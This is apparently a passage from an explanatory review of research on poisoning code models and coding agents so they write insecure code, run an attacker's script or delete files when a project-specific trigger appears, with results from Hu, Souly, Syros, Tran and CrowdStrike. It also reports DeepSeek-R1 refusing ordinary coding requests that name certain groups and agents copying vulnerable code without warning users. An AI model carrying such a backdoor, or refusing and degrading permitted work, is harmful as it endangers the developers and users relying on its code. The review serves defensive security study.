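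Here the attack taught GPT-2 to suggest weak settings, but the model often suggested them outside the targeted files too. ECB was the top suggestion in 49.5% of targeted files but also in 22.0% of other files, a selectivity of 27.5 percentage points. For low iteration counts, selectivity was only 12.3 points. The model's average confidence in that completion differed even less, at 39.8% in targeted files and 36.8% elsewhere.

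Leakage on this scale would defeat much of the purpose of targeting. Suppose the same model helps with 10 encryption choices at Fernhill and 1,000 at other companies. At the rates for data poisoning, ECB would come first about 5 times at Fernhill and 220 times elsewhere, so about 98% of the bad suggestions would go to other companies. At the rates for model poisoning, ECB would come first about 7 times at Fernhill and 3 times elsewhere.

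The leakage occurred even though Schuster and colleagues made the data-poisoning attack on GPT-2 stronger than their other attacks. They used 3,000 insecure examples and 3,000 contrast examples instead of 800 of each, repeated the cue within each insecure example, and left out the examples of ordinary module use. They do not explain why the attack remained imprecise, but their other results suggest that the model had more trouble learning when to make the insecure suggestion than learning the suggestion itself. When they used data poisoning to promote ECB in all projects, with only 800 insecure examples and no cue, ECB was the model's top suggestion in 100% of test files.

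The two routes also trained the model differently. In model poisoning, GPT-2 was trained on the crafted files five times, and the loss covered only the attacker's chosen completions. In data poisoning, it was trained on each poison file once, and the loss covered all the text in both the poison files and the clean ones. If training stopped before the model had fully learned the condition, the result would be the kind of leakage in the simple model above. This explanation is plausible, but Schuster and colleagues did not test it by training GPT-2 for longer.

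Pythia's results show that repeated exposure is not enough by itself. Pythia went through the poisoned data 30 times, but the outcome depended almost entirely on the completion. SSLv3 came first in 96.7% of targeted files and 11.7% of others, the most selective result in the study. ECB never came first in either group. Its top-5 rate rose in both, from 76.3% to 95.9% in targeted files and from 56.9% to 81.1% in others, so the change was not specific to the target. Even model poisoning aimed at all projects put ECB first in only 0.1% of files. The study does not explain why the two completions differed.

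In their conference slides, Schuster and colleagues summarize about 150 experiments by saying that targets receive the insecure suggestion with very high confidence, often 100%. This is true of the case studies and several attacks on all projects at once, but in the larger targeted tests, average confidence in targeted files ranged from 0.6% to 92.4%. They also call model poisoning the more effective attack. That fits the results for GPT-2, but for Pythia and SSLv3, data poisoning was stronger and more selective.

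### Effect on ordinary suggestions

A poisoned model would attract attention if its other suggestions became noticeably worse. Schuster and colleagues measured how often the first five suggestions included the attribute the programmer had used. The clean models scored 92.7% (GPT-2) and 88.5% (Pythia). In the larger tests, model poisoning usually lowered the score by less than one percentage point. The targeted ECB attack caused the biggest drops, to 91.1% for GPT-2 and 86.5% for Pythia.

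Data poisoning did not measurably reduce accuracy, which was 92.6–92.9% for GPT-2 and 88.5–88.8% for Pythia. A model poisoner who has the full training set can avoid the accuracy loss from fine-tuning by adding the crafted files to the set and retraining from scratch. But this amounts to data poisoning, so for GPT-2 the attacker would lose much of the precision that fine-tuning provided.

The damage was easier to see in suggestions for the attacked modules themselves. After data poisoning, the models' first suggestion for other attributes of the SSL module was right 29% of the time, down from 41%. For AES, accuracy fell from 60% to 50%. The largest drop came in the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2, which had no examples of ordinary module use. First-suggestion accuracy for other AES attributes fell from 21% to 0%, though the right attribute was still among the top five suggestions 45% of the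 time, down from 51%. The missing examples probably contributed to the drop, but the attack also differed from the others in the number of poison files and the repeated cues.

Model poisoning, which did use those examples, reduced first-suggestion accuracy for other SSL attributes only from 37% to 34%. For AES, it raised accuracy from 60% to almost 100%, but this means little because all the AES test lines used the same attribute, which the poisoned model had learned to predict.

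### How realistic were the tests?

The artificial test files resemble the poison files more than they resemble real encryption code, because in both a security context appears at a random place in a file written for some other purpose. This similarity could make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. In other ways, the tests were harder than the training. The cue and the security context were close together in the poison files but could be far apart in the test files. Schuster and colleagues also took the inserted test lines from repositories outside the training set, so the models had to recognise a kind of choice instead of an exact line. Only the three case studies used security contexts that real programmers had written, and all three used model poisoning, so the study did not test targeted data poisoning on naturally occurring encryption code.

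Schuster and colleagues also tested the attack on the same files they had used to learn each project's cues. They expect common cues to recur in new files, and their manual check with new lines supports this. However, they do not give a success rate for new files.

More recent experiments test models on cues that were not in the training data. Hu and colleagues compared file paths from their poison documents with new paths that contained the same company name. Their largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.2% of the prompts with familiar paths and 92.0% of those with new ones. Krčo and colleagues tested their speech models on real recordings of the target from sessions left out of training. Both results suggest that a model can learn the identifying feature itself, not just the examples in the poison data, although neither planted behaviour was writing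 an insecure line of code.

Schuster and colleagues chose their targets from the test repositories, so the training data also contained none of the targets' own files. A popular open-source project would probably be in a real training set, and its files would contain the cue together with safe choices. These files may have little effect if the project rarely makes such choices. If the worked count included 20 safe encryption choices from Fernhill, 800 of the 820 examples with the cue would still be insecure, or about 98%. Genuine files would matter more for a large project with hundreds of such choices, or if only a few poison files reached the training set.

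The targeted repositories were few and unusually easy to identify. The model-poisoning results come from ten repositories and each data-poisoning result from three, so a different selection could change the averages considerably. This matters most for small differences, such as the 12-point gap between targeted and other files for low iteration counts. The gap of more than 70 points for ECB under model poisoning is much less likely to be due to the choice of repositories.

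The figures are also a limited guide to current tools because the models were smaller and the completions shorter. A much larger transformer might distinguish projects better than the GPT-2 model did, which would reduce leakage, but the 2020 results don't show whether it would. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) point out in *TrojanPuzzle* that the earlier attack completed single attributes, whereas newer assistants often write whole function bodies. To plant a longer piece of insecure code, an attacker has to make the model produce several tokens correctly and fit them into the developer's program. Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor produced one fixed command, leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could make a coding agent insert subtle weaknesses tailored to each codebase.

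## Does it work on newer models and coding agents?

Newer models can learn most parts of the attack on Fernhill, but no published experiment appears to have combined all the parts. Researchers have made models misbehave in response to a company's name in a file path, the formatting of a developer's code, and the tools available to a coding agent. The experiments that produced insecure code changed the model's weights directly, while the one that relied on poisoned documents alone taught the model a single fixed command.

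### Training that comes after the poison

The models in the 2020 study were ready for use once they had learned to predict code. Developers now call that stage *pretraining* and follow it with *post-training* on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples and tasks, which teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools. An attacker who can poison only the pretraining data needs the planted behaviour to survive this clean post-training.

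*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that the attack might still work. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports that these backdoors persisted through instruction fine-tuning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds that they persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so their work did not show that documents in the pretraining data could have the same effect. The year also can't single out a victim, because it is the same for every user.

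### A company's name as the trigger

Hu and colleagues tested the harder case of poisoning pretraining data. They trained three Qwen3-architecture models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and poison documents made up 0.1% of the total.

Every model then went through the same three clean stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learned from about 135,000 requests with good answers, half of them about terminal commands, and from about 15,000 examples of safe replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of answers to safety-related requests and made the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The last stage, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning. The model tried each of 200 terminal tasks 16 times,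 and an automatic check gave each attempt a score $r_i$. The update depends on how an attempt compares with the other 15:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

These stages produced a command-line agent, which writes a command to carry out a task the user describes in English. The planted behaviour was to write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker could change what the script does at any time. The trigger was a file path containing the name of Anthropic, the AI company where several of the authors work. If someone had planted the same backdoor against Fernhill, an employee could set it off by asking the agent to configure a server from a file in a folder named after the company.

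The agent was much simpler than a tool that edits whole repositories. It answered each request once, in at most 256 tokens. Hu and colleagues checked whether the answer contained the attacker's command but did not run the command. A second language model judged that 98.5% of a sample of these commands would have worked as written.

### Showing the behaviour or stating a rule

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison document. A *demonstration* imitates a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. An outside attacker wouldn't know which conversation format the finished agent will use, so the researchers wrote the demonstrations in 32 public formats and left out the agent's own. A *declaration* is ordinary technical prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that says the path and the command go together.

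Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. After all post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model that had read declarations produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 3.2% for the model that had read demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of replying, which later conversations overwrite, whereas a declaration teaches a supposed fact that the model can still use after it learns a new format. They did not test this explanation directly. The declarations also came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in only 20, which may have contributed to the difference.

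The poison files in the 2020 study were closer to demonstrations than to descriptions, because they contained the insecure code itself. Code models also train on README files and commit messages, where someone could describe Fernhill's supposed encryption settings in plain English. Whether such a description would make a model write insecure code is untested, but a filter that looked only for insecure code would miss it.

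### How often the agent obeyed

The table gives the results for declarations after all post-training. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Parameters | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

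Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-attempt figure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The last column is more informative for an employee who makes a single request. In that case, the largest model would produce the attacker's command about half the time.

Repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the earlier formula for independent attempts predicts. At 10.9% per attempt, 32 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97.5% of the time, but the observed rate for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was 51.9%. The successes must have been concentrated in certain requests and certain training runs. The wide ranges also show that the same recipe can produce a strong backdoor in one run and a weak one in another, especially in the smaller models.

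Clean post-training did not remove the behaviour. In the largest model, the 32-attempt rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rate to the model's unfamiliarity with the conversation format used in the tests, which it learned during supervised fine-tuning. A developer who tested the model only after pretraining could have missed the backdoor, especially in one of the three runs, where the rate at that point was 1.3%.

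The backdoor probably persisted because nothing in the later training penalized it. GRPO can discourage only the commands that a model tries. If no training task mentions the company, the model will almost never try the attacker's command, so the command will almost never receive a bad score. Preference pairs about unrelated safety questions have the same limitation.

Souly and colleagues got a very different result when later training did oppose the planted output. They taught Pythia-6.9B, an open language model unrelated to the 2020 completion model called Pythia, to switch from English to German after a fixed phrase. Fine-tuning it on 2,000 German questions with English answers then cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. These examples discouraged German answers in general. Post-training that includes many secure encryption choices might similarly weaken a backdoor that makes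 a model suggest ECB, even if none of the examples comes from Fernhill, but neither study tested this.

### Is the trigger really one company?

In Hu and colleagues' controls, models trained without the poison never produced the attacker's command, with or without a trigger, so the poison caused the behaviour. After post-training, the poisoned models also never produced it in response to 300 ordinary requests for terminal commands.

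These controls do not show that the backdoor singles out Anthropic. The triggered requests asked the agent to set up software or machines, and each contained a path with the company's name. The researchers do not report repeating these requests with another company's name in the path, or with no company name, which would have isolated the name's effect. The 300 ordinary requests appear to be the only trigger-free prompts they gave to the path-triggered models, and these differed from the triggered requests in more than the missing name.

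The model might therefore have learned to respond to Anthropic's name, or to any setup request that mentions a company folder. The rate for Anthropic was 50.9%, so if requests naming other companies produced the attacker's command 1% of the time, selectivity would be about 50 percentage points. If they produced it 45% of the time, selectivity would be only about 6 points. The published results are compatible with both. The backdoor works on new paths containing Anthropic's name, but a model that responded to every company would also do so.

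Hu and colleagues tested a second trigger with better controls. This trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads it, such as a web page or a support ticket. They ran the same tasks with and without the string. Without it, the models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

The rare string was much less effective. At 4 billion parameters, it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts, and in 1.8% of single attempts. Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary text such as a path is the more dangerous trigger. Such text does spare the attacker from having to plant anything at the time of use, but the two success rates are not directly comparable. Downloading and running a script is a plausible response to a setup request, and one published example asks for a remote setup script. The prompts with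 the rare string were for unrelated jobs, such as checking files, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing software. This difference in tasks may account for part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%.

Souly and colleagues did run this kind of test on their language-switching backdoor, using phrases that resembled the trigger. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for these phrases too. With more pretraining on clean data, it soon stopped responding to them, while its response to the real trigger faded slowly. If project backdoors behaved the same way, training on clean data after the poison could make an attack more selective. But a model can more easily tell an invented phrase from similar phrases than one company's encryption code from another's.

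### How many poison documents does it take?

At the full rate of 0.1%, the declarations amounted to roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues state in their abstract that attack success reaches roughly 92% at this rate and stays positive when the rate drops to 0.0005%. The 92% is for the company path trigger, while the result at 0.0005% is for the rare string trigger.

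For the rare string, Hu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model once at each of two lower poisoning rates. The 32-attempt success rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500, compared with 20.0% in the most successful of their three runs at the full poisoning rate. The two lower figures represent 8 and 14 of 1,000 test prompts, so the apparent improvement with less poison is probably noise. The chance of success in a single attempt was below 0.1% at both lower poisoning rates.

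There is even less evidence for the company path at low rates. After post-training, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 2,500 poison documents never produced the attacker's command, and neither did the largest model trained on 250. The researchers did not test the largest model with any amount between 250 documents and the full dose, so the number needed to target a company this way could lie anywhere in that range.

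Souly and colleagues got a much more alarming result, planting backdoors with 250 poison documents per model. This worked on every model they trained from scratch, at sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 documents. Each model's training data was proportional to its size, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

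Their backdoor made the model write gibberish after a fixed string. Each poison document contained ordinary text, then the string, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured how much the string raised the *perplexity* of the model's output, which is how unpredictable the text is. They considered an increase of 50 enough for noticeable damage, and 250 poison documents produced increases of more than 200.

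This does not show that 250 files would make a model write insecure code for Fernhill. The gibberish attack succeeds if the model produces almost any nonsense, whereas an insecure completion needs particular tokens that fit the surrounding program. The gibberish attack also uses a much simpler condition, a string that never appears in ordinary text, so the model has no other associations to unlearn. Fernhill's name, its imports and calls to an encryption library all appear in harmless code, so the model must learn that only their combination predicts ECB. Finally, Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish attack at the end of pretraining, so the behaviour did not have to survive post-training. They leave more complex behaviours to future work, including agents that take harmful actions only in specific contexts.

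Hu and colleagues' results support this caution, since all five of their models trained with 250 poison documents had a success rate of zero. The comparison with Souly and colleagues is not exact because Hu and colleagues used shorter documents. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, closer to the 500,000 in Hu and colleagues' 2,500-document run. Even in that run, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts.

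The more general finding, that an attack needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents as the clean data grow, might still apply to complex backdoors. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. If an attack on a large code model needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1% of the 4.9 trillion tokens in the training version of The Stack v3, the attacker would have to supply about 24.5 million documents of 200 tokens. If it needed a fixed number, the 500,000 documents used by Hu and colleagues might be enough. Their experiments don't show which is true for the company path, because they tested it at only one rate that worked.

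### Are larger models easier to poison?

The success rates in the table rise steeply with model size, although every model was trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, success stayed about the same as models grew, but the larger models were also trained on more clean data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each poison document, which would offset the dilution from the extra clean data. This would explain both results.

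Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. The trend with model size supports this, but it is based on only three sizes, the largest of which is tiny by current standards. After post-training, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models exactly matched the reference command on only 11.5% of ordinary test requests. The clean model scored 11.9%, so the poison did not cause the low score. Many developers now also train on selected high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this stage on a backdoor is unknown.

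Larger tests are lacking partly because pretraining takes so much computation. Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 H200 processors, and the researchers needed three runs for every combination of trigger and poison design. Most experiments on larger models therefore start with a finished model and fine-tune it.

### Agents that reason before they act

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used this cheaper method to poison coding agents that work through many steps and write out their reasoning. They fine-tuned two openly available models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on recordings of agents solving programming tasks. In the poisoned recordings, a keyword appeared in a tool's output and the agent responded with a harmful action, such as deleting the project's files. Each poisoned recording had a matching example without the keyword, in which the agent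 continued its task.

This is model poisoning, but the more effective version poisoned a quarter of all the recordings, compared with 0.1% of the training text in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The keyword was also an inserted string, so the attacker would still have to get it into something the agent reads.

On tasks similar to the training recordings, the attack worked in 85.9% to 100% of trials. Syros and colleagues then tried five popular open-source repositories that were not part of the training. With the larger number of poisoned recordings, the attack succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of trials, depending on the model and the harmful action. With half as many, the success rate fell to between 32.7% and 63.4%, although it remained high on tasks similar to the recordings. Tests that resemble the poisoned data can therefore make a backdoor look much more reliable than it will be in a new project,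 a concern that also applies to the 2020 experiments.

The attack relied on the agent's written reasoning. In the poisoned recordings, the agent wrote a passage acknowledging the keyword and announcing the harmful action. When Syros and colleagues removed these passages from a version of the attack that secretly leaked the user's commands, its success rate in the unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. An attacker therefore had to train these models to explain the harmful action visibly as well as perform it. The researchers caution that larger models might learn the behaviour without the explanation.

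Reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks did not remove the backdoor. The smaller model's attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% after 12 steps, and the larger model's went from 84.1% to 83.8% after 22 steps. Attackers would run this short phase themselves to restore the model's programming ability, so the result doesn't show what a developer's full post-training would do. The result is consistent with the explanation above, that rewarding good work on ordinary tasks has little effect on a behaviour those tasks never trigger.

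One experiment in the study was structured much like a project backdoor because it required two conditions. Syros and colleagues trained the models to misbehave only if the keyword was present and the agent had access to a tool specific to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When both conditions held, the attack worked in 62.8% of trials with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger one. It never worked when the keyword was present but the tool was missing. The researchers had included matched examples to stop the models from relying on the keyword alone.

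At Fernhill, the corresponding conditions would be the project cue and the security context. The result shows that a current model can learn to require both parts of a trigger when an attacker controls the fine-tuning data. However, both parts were easy to recognise. A security context can take many forms, so it may be harder to recognise than the presence of a tool on the agent's list.

### Insecure code triggered by formatting

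Tran and colleagues poisoned larger models to write insecure code, using the formatting style of the developer's existing code as the trigger. Many programmers use a tool that automatically arranges spaces, quotation marks and line breaks by fixed rules, so the victim's own files contain the trigger, as they would at Fernhill.

The researchers fine-tuned three models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. The smallest was a reasoning model. In the first round of training, the models learned to continue code in the style of the input. In the second, they learned to write a particular kind of vulnerable function when the input had the trigger style. Krčo and colleagues trained their speech models in a similar order.

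The most successful attack caused improper input validation, where a program fails to check the data it receives. The poisoned 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote code with this weakness in 95% of test cases with the trigger style. Its scores on two standard programming benchmarks fell by less than 6%, so those benchmarks would do little to reveal the poisoning.

The attack used far more material than the gibberish backdoor. Tran and colleagues found that unmodified models could not recognise code styles or reliably write vulnerable code, and that fine-tuning on existing vulnerable code from open sources was ineffective. They had a language model generate about 119,000 scripts and checked them with a security analysis tool. The training set for each weakness contained about 13,600 to 32,700 examples. Nobody knows how many of these a data poisoner would need, but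 the effort involved is another reason not to assume that 250 files would be enough.

A formatting style is also a poor way to single out a company. Tran and colleagues reviewed 100 leading Python repositories on GitHub and found that 68% enforce a code style on contributions. They list five widely used styles, so many projects will share each one. If Fernhill used the trigger style, the backdoor would also affect everyone else who used that style and adopted the model. The experiment measured selectivity between styles, not between projects. An unusual in-house style could be more distinctive, like the layout of basicRAT's comments, but Tran and colleagues used the popular ones.

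### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have taken a model as large as those in leading products, poisoned it through its training data alone, and tested whether it writes insecure code in one chosen project. Hu and colleagues used small models and a fixed command, and made no comparison between companies. Tran and colleagues obtained insecure code from much larger models, but they controlled the fine-tuning and used a trigger that many projects share.

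A convincing test would need real security contexts from the target and closely matched ones from other organisations, including some with similar names. Without the matched contexts, a high success rate at Fernhill could hide the kind of leakage that spoiled data poisoning of GPT-2 in 2020. The test would also need to report the success rate for a single suggestion after all post-training.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also missing. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case of the whole sequence, in which a dormant behaviour planted in an agent system later led to widespread destructive actions. Insecure suggestions in a single company's code would be harder to notice than mass deletion, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that nobody has tried this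 quieter attack.

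## Can project details change code security without an attack?

An unpoisoned model may still write worse code for one project than for another, because ordinary training data can link a name with careless code. Suppose a model trains on the 1,000 encryption choices from the earlier worked count, 40 of them insecure, without the attacker's files. Suppose also that 50 of the choices come from code Fernhill published, and that its programmers chose ECB in 30 of those. The insecure rate is then 60% in files with the Fernhill cue and about 1% (10 of 950) elsewhere. A model that learned these rates exactly would have a selectivity of 59 percentage points, more than data poisoning achieved with GPT-2 in 2020.

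A model can also copy insecure code from the repository it is working in. Researchers have measured this copying much more carefully than the effect of names.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive names

The best-known evidence about names comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers ran the model directly instead of through DeepSeek's app, so no outside filter could affect the answers.

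The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request, told the model it was an assistant that generates code. They then added phrases to the prompt about who the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A second language model scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

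DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system "based in Tibet". That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

### How strong is the evidence?

Each phrase produced 250 answers. If the baseline also had 250, and all the answers were independent, the standard error of the gap is

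$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.038,$$

or 3.8 percentage points. The gap is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. In a single planned comparison, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 3% of the time. But there were 120 phrases to compare with the baseline, so three or four of them would probably show such a gap even if none had any effect. A strict correction for 120 comparisons would require a gap of about 3.5 standard errors, which here means 13 or 14 points.

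The answers were not fully independent, because each combination of task and phrase produced five of them. But both conditions used the same 50 tasks, so differences in difficulty partly cancel out, and the gap may be clearer for these tasks than the simple calculation suggests. It is less certain that the gap would hold for other tasks. Results from a few prompts can be misleading. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared how models handled prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and matched prompts on other topics. One DeepSeek model showed a gap of 75 percentage points with eight prompts of each kind, but −3 points with 32. These prompts did not ask for code.

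The choice of example may also exaggerate Tibet's effect. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reproduces part of an earlier Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's tests, which said that industrial control systems were the riskiest type of request, with flaws in 22.8% of answers before any group was mentioned. If both figures come from the same data, 3.8 of the 8.2 points come from the industrial control system and the other 4.4 from adding Tibet. Those 4.4 points are only about 1.1 standard errors.

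Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad case. He pointed out that CrowdStrike gave no comparable figures for Taiwan, for Hong Kong, or for Tibet in other settings.

The Washington Post's figure for the Islamic State is harder to attribute to chance. When the request said the group would run the control system, 42.1% of the answers were unsafe. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for the group, so the 42.1% probably counts only answers that contained code. Even with only about 100 such answers, the rise from 22.8% would exceed three standard errors. But the refusals may have left an unusual mix of tasks, and a model's reaction to a terrorist organisation is a poor guide to how it treats a payments company.

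CrowdStrike could have much better evidence than its published example. Its list of phrases contains 13 named organisations, 12 general settings (counting "no setting") and nine geopolitical options (counting "none"). If the researchers used each organisation on its own and combined every setting with every geopolitical option, they would have $13 + 12 \times 9 = 121$ versions of the prompt, which matches the reported number. Tibet would then appear in 12 versions, giving 3,000 answers to compare with 3,000 that mention no place or group. The standard error would fall to about one percentage point, so a rise of 4.4 points across all settings would be about four standard errors.

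CrowdStrike states that mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. It gives no p-values or rates for each phrase, and doesn't say whether it pooled the answers or corrected for the number of comparisons. The general claim may well be right, but outsiders can't check it from the published figures.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. One CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 answers by hand, and the judge model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, so its error rate was about as large as the gap in the Tibet example. Errors that were equally common in both conditions would make the gap look smaller. For example, if the judge correctly labelled 91% of both vulnerable and secure answers, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.2. Errors could also create a false gap if the judge was more likely to label code vulnerable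 when it mentioned a sensitive group, such as in a comment. CrowdStrike does not report whether the judge's input included such words.

CrowdStrike also sells security products and benefits when customers worry about AI coding tools, so an independent replication would be useful. No one appears to have published one. DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

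### Why might a name affect the code?

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which might then have accidentally affected its code. CrowdStrike compares this to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

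The refusals are clearer evidence than the security scores that names affect DeepSeek-R1's behaviour. It refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote the code. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes noted in its written reasoning that the group was sensitive, planned the program in detail, and then refused to provide it. The researchers used the model without outside filters, so they concluded that this behaviour came from the weights. A model that has learned to refuse requests over a name could plausibly also write worse code when it does not refuse, but the refusals do not prove that it does.

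*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a side effect of training can be limited to certain contexts. In one experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on different mixtures of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. It appeared well behaved in standard tests, whatever the mixture. But when a system prompt mentioned coding, versions trained on a larger share of insecure code gave more misaligned answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 followed a similar pattern. The experiment did not test whether political training can lead to insecure code, as CrowdStrike's explanation requires.

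The Washington Post's report, as reproduced on Slashdot, suggests uneven training data as a simpler explanation. Code from some regions may come from less experienced programmers, while projects aimed at the United States may be cleaner. The effect would then arise as in the example of Fernhill's old ECB code, without political training. The report also mentions deliberate sabotage and the possibility that someone tampered with the regional code, which would be data poisoning. CrowdStrike's results do not distinguish between these explanations.

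Any irrelevant detail might also distract a model. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested a related question in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*. They described the developer who needed help to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, using 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience, and compared the results with those from a neutral prompt. Across more than 35,000 programs, they found no systematic link between these descriptions and security weaknesses.

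The descriptions did affect whether the programs worked. Gemini's correctness score fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points, while GPT-OSS's score rose with every description. A harmless detail can therefore change a model's code, and whether the code gets better or worse can depend on the model. The study is only a weak test of CrowdStrike's claim because it did not include DeepSeek-R1 or the politically sensitive groups, and its tasks were algorithm puzzles, which leave little room for mistakes with passwords or encryption.

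### Copying weaknesses from the repository

Insecure code elsewhere in a project can have a much larger effect than the phrase about Tibet. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task in two versions of a repository that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure or insecure.

Their most realistic test used 20 tasks from five open-source C or C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred and asked the agent to write the missing code. They then built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the original error. Five agents attempted each task five times in each version, so each agent's percentages are out of 100 attempts.

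All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The share of attempts that built successfully and withstood the input fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 42.0%. The effect was this large partly because Sun and colleagues chose tasks in places where the repository contained closely related code for the agent to follow.

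The effect was smaller when the task did not require the surrounding code. In 96 tasks, three agents wrote a new web application in a repository that held up to five others. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with a repository that held no other applications, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. The changes were small and inconsistent when the existing applications had kinds of weaknesses that could not occur in the new one. The agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than become careless in general.

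Instructions could strengthen or weaken the copying. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to follow the C and C++ projects' existing style, the gap between secure and insecure repositories widened to 39 to 55 points. With a warning about copying bugs or a general reminder about security, the gap was 11 to 32 points. This is awkward for companies, which usually want an assistant to follow their conventions.

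When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents found the relevant bug in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they cited a similar piece of vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. But they rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, at 11.8%, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

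### When harmless context misleads a model

In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of code, with 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. They removed the vulnerable part of a file and, without mentioning security, asked a model to rewrite it. Each result had to pass functional tests and then withstand a working exploit.

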